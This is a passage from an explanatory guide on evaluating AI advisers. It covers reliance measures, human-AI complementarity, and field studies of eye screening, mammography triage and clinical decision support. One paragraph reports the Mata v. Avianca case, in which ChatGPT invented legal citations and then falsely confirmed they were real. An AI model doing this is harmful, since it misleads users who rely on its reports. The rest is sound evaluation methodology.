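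The trial must include some cases that the office knows the chatbot gets wrong. If every answer is right, a tenant who believes everything gets a perfect score, and the trial can't detect overreliance. Among the caseworkers, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds on the questions the control group found easiest. The office should use invented households for these cases and tell tenants about the errors afterwards, so that nobody loses money.

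Before the first tenant takes part, the office should write down the outcome it will judge by and how it will calculate it. The office had seven candidate measures for the rent subsidy, from correct decisions to wellbeing. If the chatbot affects none of them, and each independently has a 5% chance of showing a difference by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. An office that chose its outcome afterwards could report a measure that happened to show a difference and call the trial a success.

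A gain can also look larger or smaller depending on how it is expressed. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that the caseworker chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40%. This is probably the same gain of about 21 percentage points, expressed as a share of the 49% that caseworkers scored without the chatbot.

The last step is to follow up with people, because a single session can't show what happens once the novelty has worn off. The caseworker chatbot also went through a 14-week pilot, during which use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that some harms build up over many conversations, even when each reply looks acceptable on its own. For example, a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months might gradually come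 to depend on it. The paper suggests studying logs of real conversations as well as running controlled trials, since logs contain rare events that a small trial would miss. The housing office should at least contact its tenants after the officers have ruled, to learn who applied and who got the money.

### Two measures of reliance

To measure reliance, researchers usually ask people for a judgement before and after they see the system's answer. Two shares summarise what happens when the person and the system disagree. R1 is the share of users who switch from a wrong first judgement to the system's right answer. R2 is the share who keep their right first judgement when the system is wrong.

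*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced these two measures, which the literature calls "relative AI reliance" (RAIR) for R1 and "relative self-reliance" (RSR) for R2. Ideally, both would equal 1 (*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 2025). People who always follow the system have an R1 of 1 and an R2 of 0, and people who never follow it have the reverse.

Suppose 1,000 tenants each judge whether they qualify for the rent subsidy, and 60% are right on their own. The chatbot is right 90% of the time, both for tenants who are right on their own and for those who are wrong.

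| Tenant's first judgement | Chatbot's answer | Tenants | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 540 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | 360 | 360 × R1 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 60 × R2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |

If tenants who agree with the chatbot keep their answer, the number who are right in the end is

540 + 360 × R1 + 60 × R2

With R1 and R2 at one half, 750 tenants end up with the right answer, compared with 600 who were right alone and 900 for whom the chatbot was right. They would get the same result by tossing a coin whenever they disagreed with the chatbot. If a trial reported only the rise from 600 to 750, readers could therefore conclude that tenants had weighed the advice, even though they had shown no ability to tell good advice from bad.

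To beat the chatbot, the tenants need more than 900 right answers. With R1 at 0.9, they have 864 plus 60 × R2, so R2 must exceed 0.6. If R1 is below five sixths, they can't beat the chatbot even if they reject all its errors. Beating their own score is far easier, because even tenants who accepted every error would manage it if they also accepted more than one in six of the chatbot's corrections.

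Measures based only on final answers are less informative. When R1 and R2 are both one half, 720 of the 900 tenants who get a right answer end up agreeing with it, so tenants appear to follow good advice 80% of the time. But 540 of those 720 already held that view. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used these older measures and ten used the approach behind R1 and R2.

The caseworker trial did not record first judgements, but its results allow a rough estimate of both shares. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22% alone and 65% when every suggestion was right. If the suggestions misled no one who already knew the answer, they raised the score by 43 of a possible 78 points, so R1 is about 0.55. On easy questions, accuracy fell by two thirds after a wrong suggestion, so R2 is about one third. With these values, 758 of the 1,000 tenants would end up right, hardly more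 than with coin tosses. The two estimates come from different questions, so the total is only an illustration.

The most accurate chatbots helped these caseworkers most, but only slightly more than fairly accurate ones did. Caseworkers scored 73.2% when 80% to 93% of the chatbot's suggestions were right, and 76.3% when 96% to 100% were right. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau". A buyer in this position would probably gain more by helping staff recognise good advice than by paying for a more accurate model.

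R2 is difficult to measure because it depends only on tenants who were right and then saw a wrong answer, and there were just 60 of them among the 1,000. To estimate R2 to within about 10 percentage points either way, the office needs roughly 100 such cases, which means nearly 1,700 judgements at the chatbot's normal error rate. If the office deliberately makes three answers in ten wrong, it needs only about 560. It needs more if each tenant judges several cases, because one person's judgements resemble each other. Planting errors may also make tenants warier than they would be with the real chatbot, which would make R2 look too high.

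Asking for a first judgement can also change the result, as it did with the veterinary radiologists. The office could split the tenants who get the chatbot into two groups and ask only one group to judge before using it. If the two groups make similar decisions, R1 and R2 are probably a fair guide to normal use. If their decisions differ, the group that went straight to the chatbot gives the better estimate of its benefit, and the other group helps to explain that benefit.

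Both measures weight all errors equally, but by the office's estimates, ignoring good advice to apply costs 30 times as much as ignoring good advice not to apply. The office should calculate R1 and R2 separately for "you should apply" and "you don't qualify", then add up the cost of the final decisions.

### How often people with AI beat both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. To compare different kinds of score, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

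People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. That comparison varied a great deal:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Tasks with a choice between set options | −0.27 |
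| Tasks that involve creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, because it is based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. A tenant deciding whether to apply is doing the less favourable kind of task.

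Two tasks from one of the experiments show how much it matters whether people or the AI are better at the task. The AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the pooled results don't test it.

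They also found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the two.

The experiments predate most use of chatbots, but a newer analysis has a similar result. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find experiments with generative AI and extract the figures. By 26 October the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong. But hardly any of the studies were in the earlier analysis, which makes the agreement between the two more convincing.

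Only 171 of the 1,955 results came with a score for AI alone, so for the rest we can't tell whether people would have done better by leaving the task to the AI. The new analysis also found that paid online workers gained less from AI than other participants, which is another reason for the office to recruit real tenants. It found that people gained more when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no clear effect of explanations. Neither analysis can establish what caused such differences, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

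### The conditions for beating both

To see what would have to change for people with an AI system to do better than either people or the system alone, a builder can look beyond the averages and count cases, as Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) do in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. People with the system beat the system alone if they overrule it rightly more often than wrongly, since they gain a right answer when the system was wrong and lose one when it was right. The paper calls this condition "human correction". By the same reasoning, people with the system beat people alone if they switch to its answer rightly more often than wrongly, which is "algorithmic correction". If users never abandon an answer they and the system agree on, they beat both people alone and the system alone exactly when the two conditions hold.

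In the rent-subsidy example, the conditions are

60 × R2 > 360 × (1 − R1)

360 × R1 > 60 × (1 − R2)

With R1 at 0.9, human correction requires R2 to exceed 0.6, as before. If the system is more accurate than its users, human correction is enough, because any result more accurate than the system's is also more accurate than the users'.

Doing better than a coin toss isn't enough. If R1 and R2 are both 0.6, tenants follow most of the good advice they need and reject most of the bad, but only 792 end up right. They have six times as many chances to overrule the chatbot wrongly as rightly, so they have to be much more willing to accept its answer than to reject it.

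The requirement becomes stricter as models improve. If the chatbot were right 98% of the time, only 12 of the 1,000 tenants would be right when the chatbot was wrong, while 392 would be wrong when it was right. Even if all 12 kept their right answers, about 97% of the 392 would have to accept the chatbot's correction for the tenants to score higher than the chatbot alone. With a model that strong, the office should expect the chatbot alone to score higher on complete write-ups of the cases, though it still needs the tenant to supply the facts.

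How much a system can help also depends on whether its users make the same mistakes. If the 90% chatbot failed only in cases that tenants also got wrong, they could never correct it, and the best possible result would be 900 correct answers out of 1,000. If it failed only in cases that tenants got right, careful tenants could reach 1,000. A chatbot that learned the rules from the same outdated leaflet as the tenants is therefore less useful to them than an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes.

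Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical datasets. In each, clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI and then made a final decision. R1 and R2 in the table are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
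| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

In the last three tasks, clinicians working alone were at least as accurate as the AI, and clinicians with AI were more accurate than either alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than clinicians alone, and their corrections did not improve on it. This fits the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis. The conditions are true by arithmetic, so the data can't test them, but the data do show how often clinicians met them.

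Campagner and colleagues' counts for the four failures suggest that clinicians were too reluctant to change their minds, perhaps partly because they had recorded a diagnosis first. They kept at least 85% of their right judgements when the AI was wrong, but accepted no more than 41% of its corrections. Radiologists reading knee scans were right to overrule the AI 202 times and wrong to do so 238 times. The paper attributes the failures to the opposite fault, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But a warning to be more sceptical of the AI would probably have made the clinicians' results worse.

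The X-ray result also shows why a trial should record what happens when the person and the system agree. Clinicians abandoned 16 of the 177 answers that they and the AI had both got right, and corrected 10 of the 14 that both had got wrong. The second look may have helped them regardless of the AI's advice. This was also the smallest dataset, with 288 decisions about only 12 X-rays, so the large gain may not hold for other images.

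### Right answers followed for bad reasons

Even a high R1 and a high R2 don't prove that users can judge a system's answers. If the office words its planted errors clumsily and tenants reject them for that reason, R2 will be high, but the same tenants may believe a well-written wrong answer. Similarly, a tenant may switch to a right answer only because the chatbot sounds official.

Karnatak and colleagues make this objection to behavioural measures in general. They call deference to a system uninformed when people accept its answer because that is easiest, informed when reliable signals justify accepting it, and misinformed when people rely on misleading signals, such as a confidence figure unrelated to accuracy. Telling misinformed users to look more carefully may not help, because they will pay more attention to the misleading signals.

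The American court case *Mata v. Avianca* illustrates the danger of asking a chatbot to check its own answers. Two lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. When others questioned whether the cases existed, one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT, which replied that they were real. A trial that ends after the chatbot's first reply would miss this kind of failure, so the office should let tenants ask "Are you sure?" and watch what they do with the response.

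R1 and R2 have a reasonable defence only as long as the chatbot's later errors resemble those in the trial. People sensibly follow a pharmacist's advice without examining the evidence for it, and if tenants reliably reject wrong answers, their reasons may seem unimportant. But the next version of the model may make different errors, and tenants who relied on clumsy wording to spot wrong answers will then have nothing to warn them. Knowing tenants' reasons therefore helps the office predict whether a good result will last.

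Karnatak and colleagues suggest that evaluators examine whether users can, without unreasonable effort, find the evidence for a claim and tell whether it supports the claim. They also suggest examining whether the system keeps its warnings when a user asks for confirmation. Evaluators should also check whether users can correct the answer with their own knowledge. They should report these results separately and set a minimum for each, since good sources don't make up for false confidence.

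The office could turn these suggestions into tests. It could give some tenants a right ruling that states the wrong household size, and count how many correct it. It could give others a right ruling with a quotation from an irrelevant rule, and compare them with tenants who see a quotation from the relevant rule. If both groups accept the ruling equally often, the quotation isn't what persuades them. Raees and Papangelis describe similar research in which the system's advice can be right while its explanation is wrong, or the reverse. The office could also ask tenants afterwards which fact decided their case. Some people judge well without being able to say how, so the office should give more weight to tenants' corrections than to their explanations.

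### What users report and what they do

Questionnaires are easier to run than any of these tests, and 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis used them. The most common asked how confident people were in their decisions, and others asked about trust, mental effort and usefulness. Raees and Papangelis conclude that such answers don't show whether people relied on the system appropriately. A person may trust a system because it agrees with her, or distrust it but still use it because she has no alternative. In the rent-subsidy example, the chatbot confirms the mistake of 40 tenants, who may well trust it more as a result.

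Users' reports are still the best evidence about some things, such as whether a tenant found the process stressful. But, like satisfaction ratings, they can't show that a decision was correct. This distinction matters in a recent trial of an assistant that Google built to help people prepare for a medical appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had favourable results. The assistant asks about people's situation, tells them what to expect, answers health questions, suggests what to ask and writes a summary.

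Google offered the trial to 5,960 adults in the United States through its health app and assigned them at random to the assistant or a control chatbot. Both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the control had only brief instructions. The analysis covers 802 people and 866 conversations. Participants reported the main outcomes themselves in a survey, which they completed after 460 of the conversations. Three clinicians who didn't know which chatbot they were judging rated 272 completed conversations.

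| Outcome | Assistant | Control chatbot | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% | Participants |
| Felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% | Participants |
| Felt confident of making the most of the visit | 81.4% | 69.6% | Participants |
| Were satisfied with the tool | 74.0% | 62.0% | Participants |
| Were likely to use it again | 76.6% | 65.8% | Participants |
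| Preparation was comprehensive at every step | 67.2% | 50.6% | Clinicians |
| Questions and summary suited the patient | 98.9% | 90.4% | Clinicians |
| Advice was medically safe at every step | 93.7% | 96.4% | Clinicians |

All the differences except the one in safety were statistically significant. The clinicians' ratings make the result much stronger than a survey alone would, since they show that the assistant improved the content of the conversations as well as people's feelings about them. But the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. Participants who felt well prepared had not necessarily had conversations that clinicians rated highly, so Google could not have used one set in place of the other.

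The trial shows that detailed instructions made the same model more useful to people preparing for appointments. It doesn't show that using the assistant is better than preparing without AI, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot. A printed list of questions would have been a natural comparison, since earlier research found that such lists encourage patients to ask more.

Many people also dropped out or were excluded after the random assignment. Of the 5,960, only 1,656 started a conversation. The researchers then removed conversations that were empty, not about health or outside the study's rules. This left 46% of conversations with the assistant and 37% of those with the control, and the groups no longer matched closely. For example, 35% of the remaining conversations with the assistant were about seeing a specialist, compared with 23% of those with the control. After adjusting for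 these differences, Tan and colleagues still found that people with the assistant felt better prepared, surer of what to ask and more satisfied. The advantages in making the most of the visit and in willingness to use the tool again were no longer statistically significant.

A follow-up survey 14 days later covered what had happened at the appointment, which is closer to what patients need. Only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then, 13 of them from the control group. Among these 59, 72% of those with the assistant said they had raised the topics they prepared, compared with 69% of those in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These answers were also self-reported. In a later trial, researchers could ask the clinicians which topics their patients raised, or record the appointments with everyone's consent.

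## Giving the model a place in a larger system of people and procedures

Most of the trials described so far test one arrangement, in which a person consults a model and then decides. The housing office could instead have its chatbot talk to tenants before any officer does, use the same model to sort applications by difficulty, or have it check each ruling before the letter goes out. The model might be equally accurate in all three roles, but its mistakes would do different harm, and different people would have to deal with them.

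| Place of the model | Accuracy it needs | Speed | Staff | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | Few missed dangers, because nobody else may see the case | Immediate | People to take the cases it passes on | Find out what happened to those it sent away |
| Sorting cases | Few serious cases at the back of the queue | Before staff start on the queue | Enough to handle every case it flags | Check a sample from the back of the queue |
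| Second opinion | Mistakes that differ from the person's own | While the person is still deciding | Time to settle disagreements | Record who was right when they disagreed |
| Safety net after a decision | Few false alarms, or staff stop reading them | Seconds, before anyone acts on the decision | Someone free to change the decision | Count the alerts that staff ignore |
| Sole reader of easy cases | Almost no misses among the cases it clears | Rarely critical | People for the cases it refuses | Have experts check cleared cases regularly |

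Whether anyone else looks at the case matters most. If the woman with the sore calf goes to a chatbot first and it tells her to rest, nobody may notice the mistake. If a nurse examines her and a model then checks the nurse's notes, the clot goes untreated only if the nurse misses it and the model fails to change her mind. That is safer, but it requires a nurse who keeps reading the alerts.

### Google's eye-screening model in Thai clinics

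Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. According to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, the country has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists. Half of the specialists work in Bangkok, while most patients live 100 km or more from the provincial hospitals where eye doctors usually practise.

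Nurses in local clinics therefore photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a distant specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports that the answer typically came back one to two weeks later. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease but could not judge how severe it was.

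A Google model identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could, in principle, return a result in under ten minutes. Beede and colleagues, most of them at Google, visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the model and interview them.

The model's builders had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any picture below a quality threshold, to avoid wrong results. In the clinics, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long journey and a missed day of work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected picture showed a healthy eye,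 and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

The system also had to upload each picture for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

A laboratory accuracy score would not have shown any of this. An unsure model is often right to decline to answer, but here the procedure treated a picture the model couldn't read almost like a finding of disease. The team fixed part of the problem without changing the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that eye specialists began to review the refused pictures alongside the patient's records and referred only patients who needed it.

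When the system worked, nurses could identify patients with the disease immediately and refer them sooner. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool. Some nurses also hoped to use the results to convince doctors who dismissed their readings.

*AI in the "Real World"* (2020) blames the failures on a poor understanding of how the clinics worked, which patients and nurses could have explained beforehand. That is fair for the problems with lighting and internet connections. But Google found the problems when a builder should, in a supervised study before wide release.

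Later studies suggest that the model remained accurate in real clinics but still rejected some pictures. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The model caught 91.4% of cases that threatened a patient's sight. The specialists who reviewed every picture as a precaution caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. A review in Retinal Physician, *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, reports that the system rejected between 8% and 39% of the pictures in this study.

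The same system has since screened more than 600,000 patients in India. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 pictures. The model rejected 947 (20.9%), while human graders found only 596 (13.1%) unreadable, so an expert could have read at least 351 of the rejected pictures. The model rejected 32.5% of pictures from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Its builders had chosen a strict setting to protect its accuracy, and they could loosen that setting for a hospital that wanted fewer rejections.

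Among patients whose pictures it accepted, the model referred everyone with severe disease for further care. But Brant and colleagues left out pictures on which their three graders could not agree. These were probably the hardest, so the model may do somewhat worse in practice.

A correct result helps only if the patient then gets treatment. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients who immediately received the model's referral went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Faster referral increased attendance, but nearly half of the patients who got an immediate result still didn't go.

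Google kept working in Thailand. *Google ร่วมมือ Perceptra ให้บริการตรวจคัดกรองภาวะเบาหวานขึ้นจอประสาทตาด้วย AI แก่ผู้ด้อยโอกาส 1 ล้านคน* (หวาง, 2025) announced a plan with Perceptra, a local company, to provide about a million free AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy over ten years. That averages about 100,000 a year in a country where 6 million people have diabetes.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

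In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need both radiologists. Its final results are in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial AI system gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

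The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include the cancers that screening missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates for both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and that screening found 29% more cancers. The table combines these figures with a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The cancers found per 1,000 women and the 80.5% follow from the other numbers.

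| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

If 12% of scans go to a second radiologist after sorting, 1,000 scans take 1,120 readings instead of the 2,000 needed to read every scan twice, a 44% reduction.

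Gommers and colleagues set out to show that screening with AI was not notably worse than screening without it, and they succeeded. An equally safe result with 44% less reading is reason enough for a programme short of radiologists to adopt AI. The 12% reduction in interval cancers reported in several headlines amounts to roughly 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it, in groups of about 53,000 women each, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types and 21% fewer large ones, but these figures are based on even smaller numbers.

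The gain in cancers found is harder to interpret. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Perhaps many of the additional cancers would have been found at a later screening, in which case the women were diagnosed earlier. Others might never have caused harm, and then the women were treated unnecessarily. Only longer follow-up can show how many of each there were.

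The trial also changed the number of readers and the marks on the scans at the same time, so it can't show which change led to more cancers being found. The older marking software that Lehman and colleagues studied did not help American radiologists, which is some reason to think the extra cancers were found because of better AI or the sorting.

The Swedish programme could handle a doubtful image far more easily than a Thai clinic could, because a high score took only a little of a second radiologist's time, while a rejected eye picture could mean the patient had to travel across the province. A radiologist still read every Swedish scan, so the trial doesn't show how well AI works alone.

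### Deferral rules and the number of staff

Programmes like this one need a deferral rule, which sets in advance which cases the model passes to a person. Unlike a threshold for declining to answer, the rule also has to specify who takes the case and how soon.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 scans to read, and 60 of the women have cancer. The model flags 90% of the cancers (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of the healthy women (its specificity). Then it produces

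60 × 0.90 = 54 cancers found, and 6 missed

9,940 × 0.05 = 497 false alarms

A radiologist who looks at the 551 flagged scans will find cancer in about one in ten. As with the warnings about blood clots, most of the flags are false because the condition is rare.

The clinic can change the threshold for a flag. A lower threshold leads to fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. The figures in the first and third rows below are invented but plausible.

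| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Scans to follow up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 88% | 57 | 3 | 1,193 | 1,250 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 54 | 6 | 497 | 551 |
| High | 80% | 98% | 48 | 12 | 199 | 247 |

The low threshold misses only three cancers, but it flags 1,250 scans. If the staff can follow up only 600 in time and take them in the order they arrive, they will check fewer than half of the flagged scans and find about 27 cancers. With the middle threshold, they can check every flagged scan and find 54. They could also keep the low threshold and start with the highest scores, but after 600 scans they would have found hardly more than 54. To find the other three cancers, a clinic needs more radiologists as well as the lower threshold.

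The choice of supplier can matter as much as the threshold. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight eye-screening systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. All eight caught at least 95.8% of the most advanced cases, but the share of visits they flagged ranged from 23% to 74%. England screens about 2.2 million people a year, so human graders would have to examine between about 500,000 and 1.6 million visits, depending on the system. A buyer who compared only the share of advanced cases caught would miss this difference. The programme must also be able to treat the people it finds, and Retinal Physician notes that accepted criteria for screening require this capacity before screening starts.

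Some programmes ask people to check a random 10% of the cases that the model clears. In the example, the model clears 9,449 scans, of which 6 show cancer. Checking 10% of them takes 945 readings and will find, on average, 0.6 missed cancers. The check would reveal a serious breakdown but not a modest rise in misses, so the clinic should also record interval cancers among the women the model cleared.

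A rule can also assign some decisions to the model and the rest to people. Suppose 7,000 of the scans are clear and 3,000 are doubtful. Suppose also that the model is right on 95% of the clear scans and 70% of the doubtful ones, while the radiologists are right on 90% of the clear scans and 80% of the doubtful ones.

| Who decides | Right on clear scans | Right on doubtful scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
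| Radiologists | 6,300 | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Model | 6,650 | 2,100 | 8,750 |
| Model on clear scans, radiologists on doubtful ones | 6,650 | 2,400 | 9,050 |

The split gives the best result, and the radiologists read 3,000 scans instead of 10,000. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), Leibig and colleagues showed in 2022 that combining the strengths of radiologists and AI made breast cancer screening better than either could alone.

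The split works only if the clinic can tell in advance which scans people read better. A model's uncertainty is an imperfect guide, since a scan that is hard for the model may also be hard for the radiologist. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) instead groups cases that look the same to the available models, then tests whether human judgement still separates sick patients from healthy ones within each group. The paper applied this method to chest X-rays, using eight leading models that performed about as well as expert radiologists. Radiologists' judgement could still improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and a hospital could defer such cases to radiologists.

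### A safety net for clinicians in Kenya

When a language model comments on clinicians' work, their attention is the scarce resource. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice, see most patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check their notes. In the first version, officers had to click a button to get comments, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit automatically.

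In the system described in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), whenever an officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reads everything entered so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns. Yellow shows a bell that the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a window that she must read and acknowledge before going on, though she can still keep her decision.

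Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised a red alert whenever the officer had left out part of the patient's history, which happened constantly, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. The assistant became too slow once many officers were using it at the same time, and engineers rewrote it to reply in under three seconds on average.

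In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Independent doctors graded notes from a sample of the 39,849 visits without knowing which officers had AI Consult. The table shows how many fewer errors the officers with AI Consult made than those without it.

| Type of error | First month | After active training began |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
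| Choice of tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

In the first month, the differences in diagnosis and treatment could have been due to chance. Officers left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as in the other group, where the model ran silently. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to coach the others, showed officers real cases in which an alert had improved care, and told each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the other group.

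Training probably explains much of the improvement, but Penda had also made the assistant faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month. Officers also learned from the assistant, and the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

The study had two weaknesses. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for it and took part in the analysis. The doctors also graded written notes, and an assistant that asks for missing details will improve those notes whether or not the patient gets better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

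A randomised trial then made patients' health its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures with the assistant, which was not statistically significant. The decrease appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between clinics and officers, and the adjusted result is compatible with a much larger benefit or a small harm.

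Experts again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the assistant. It cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Some patients may have benefited a good deal. One officer told Michigan Public that an alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest, where she heard signs of a heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. But failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

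Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. A newer model might give better advice than GPT-4o, but most of this advice was already good, and officers often did not act on it. The trial deliberately added no incentives to use the assistant, so nobody yet knows whether the coaching that reduced errors in the earlier study would also improve patients' health.

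*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study in Nigeria, suggests another reason why better notes may not lead to better care. Health workers at two clinics wrote a care plan, got a second opinion from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor on site then examined the same patient and judged both versions without knowing which was which. The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had seen the patients found little or no improvement.

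The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move the worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them. Workers followed a third of the recommendations and were barely better than chance at picking the helpful ones. The model had only the worker's notes, which was part of the problem. But even when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'. A builder who relies on staff to filter out poor advice should therefore test whether they can.

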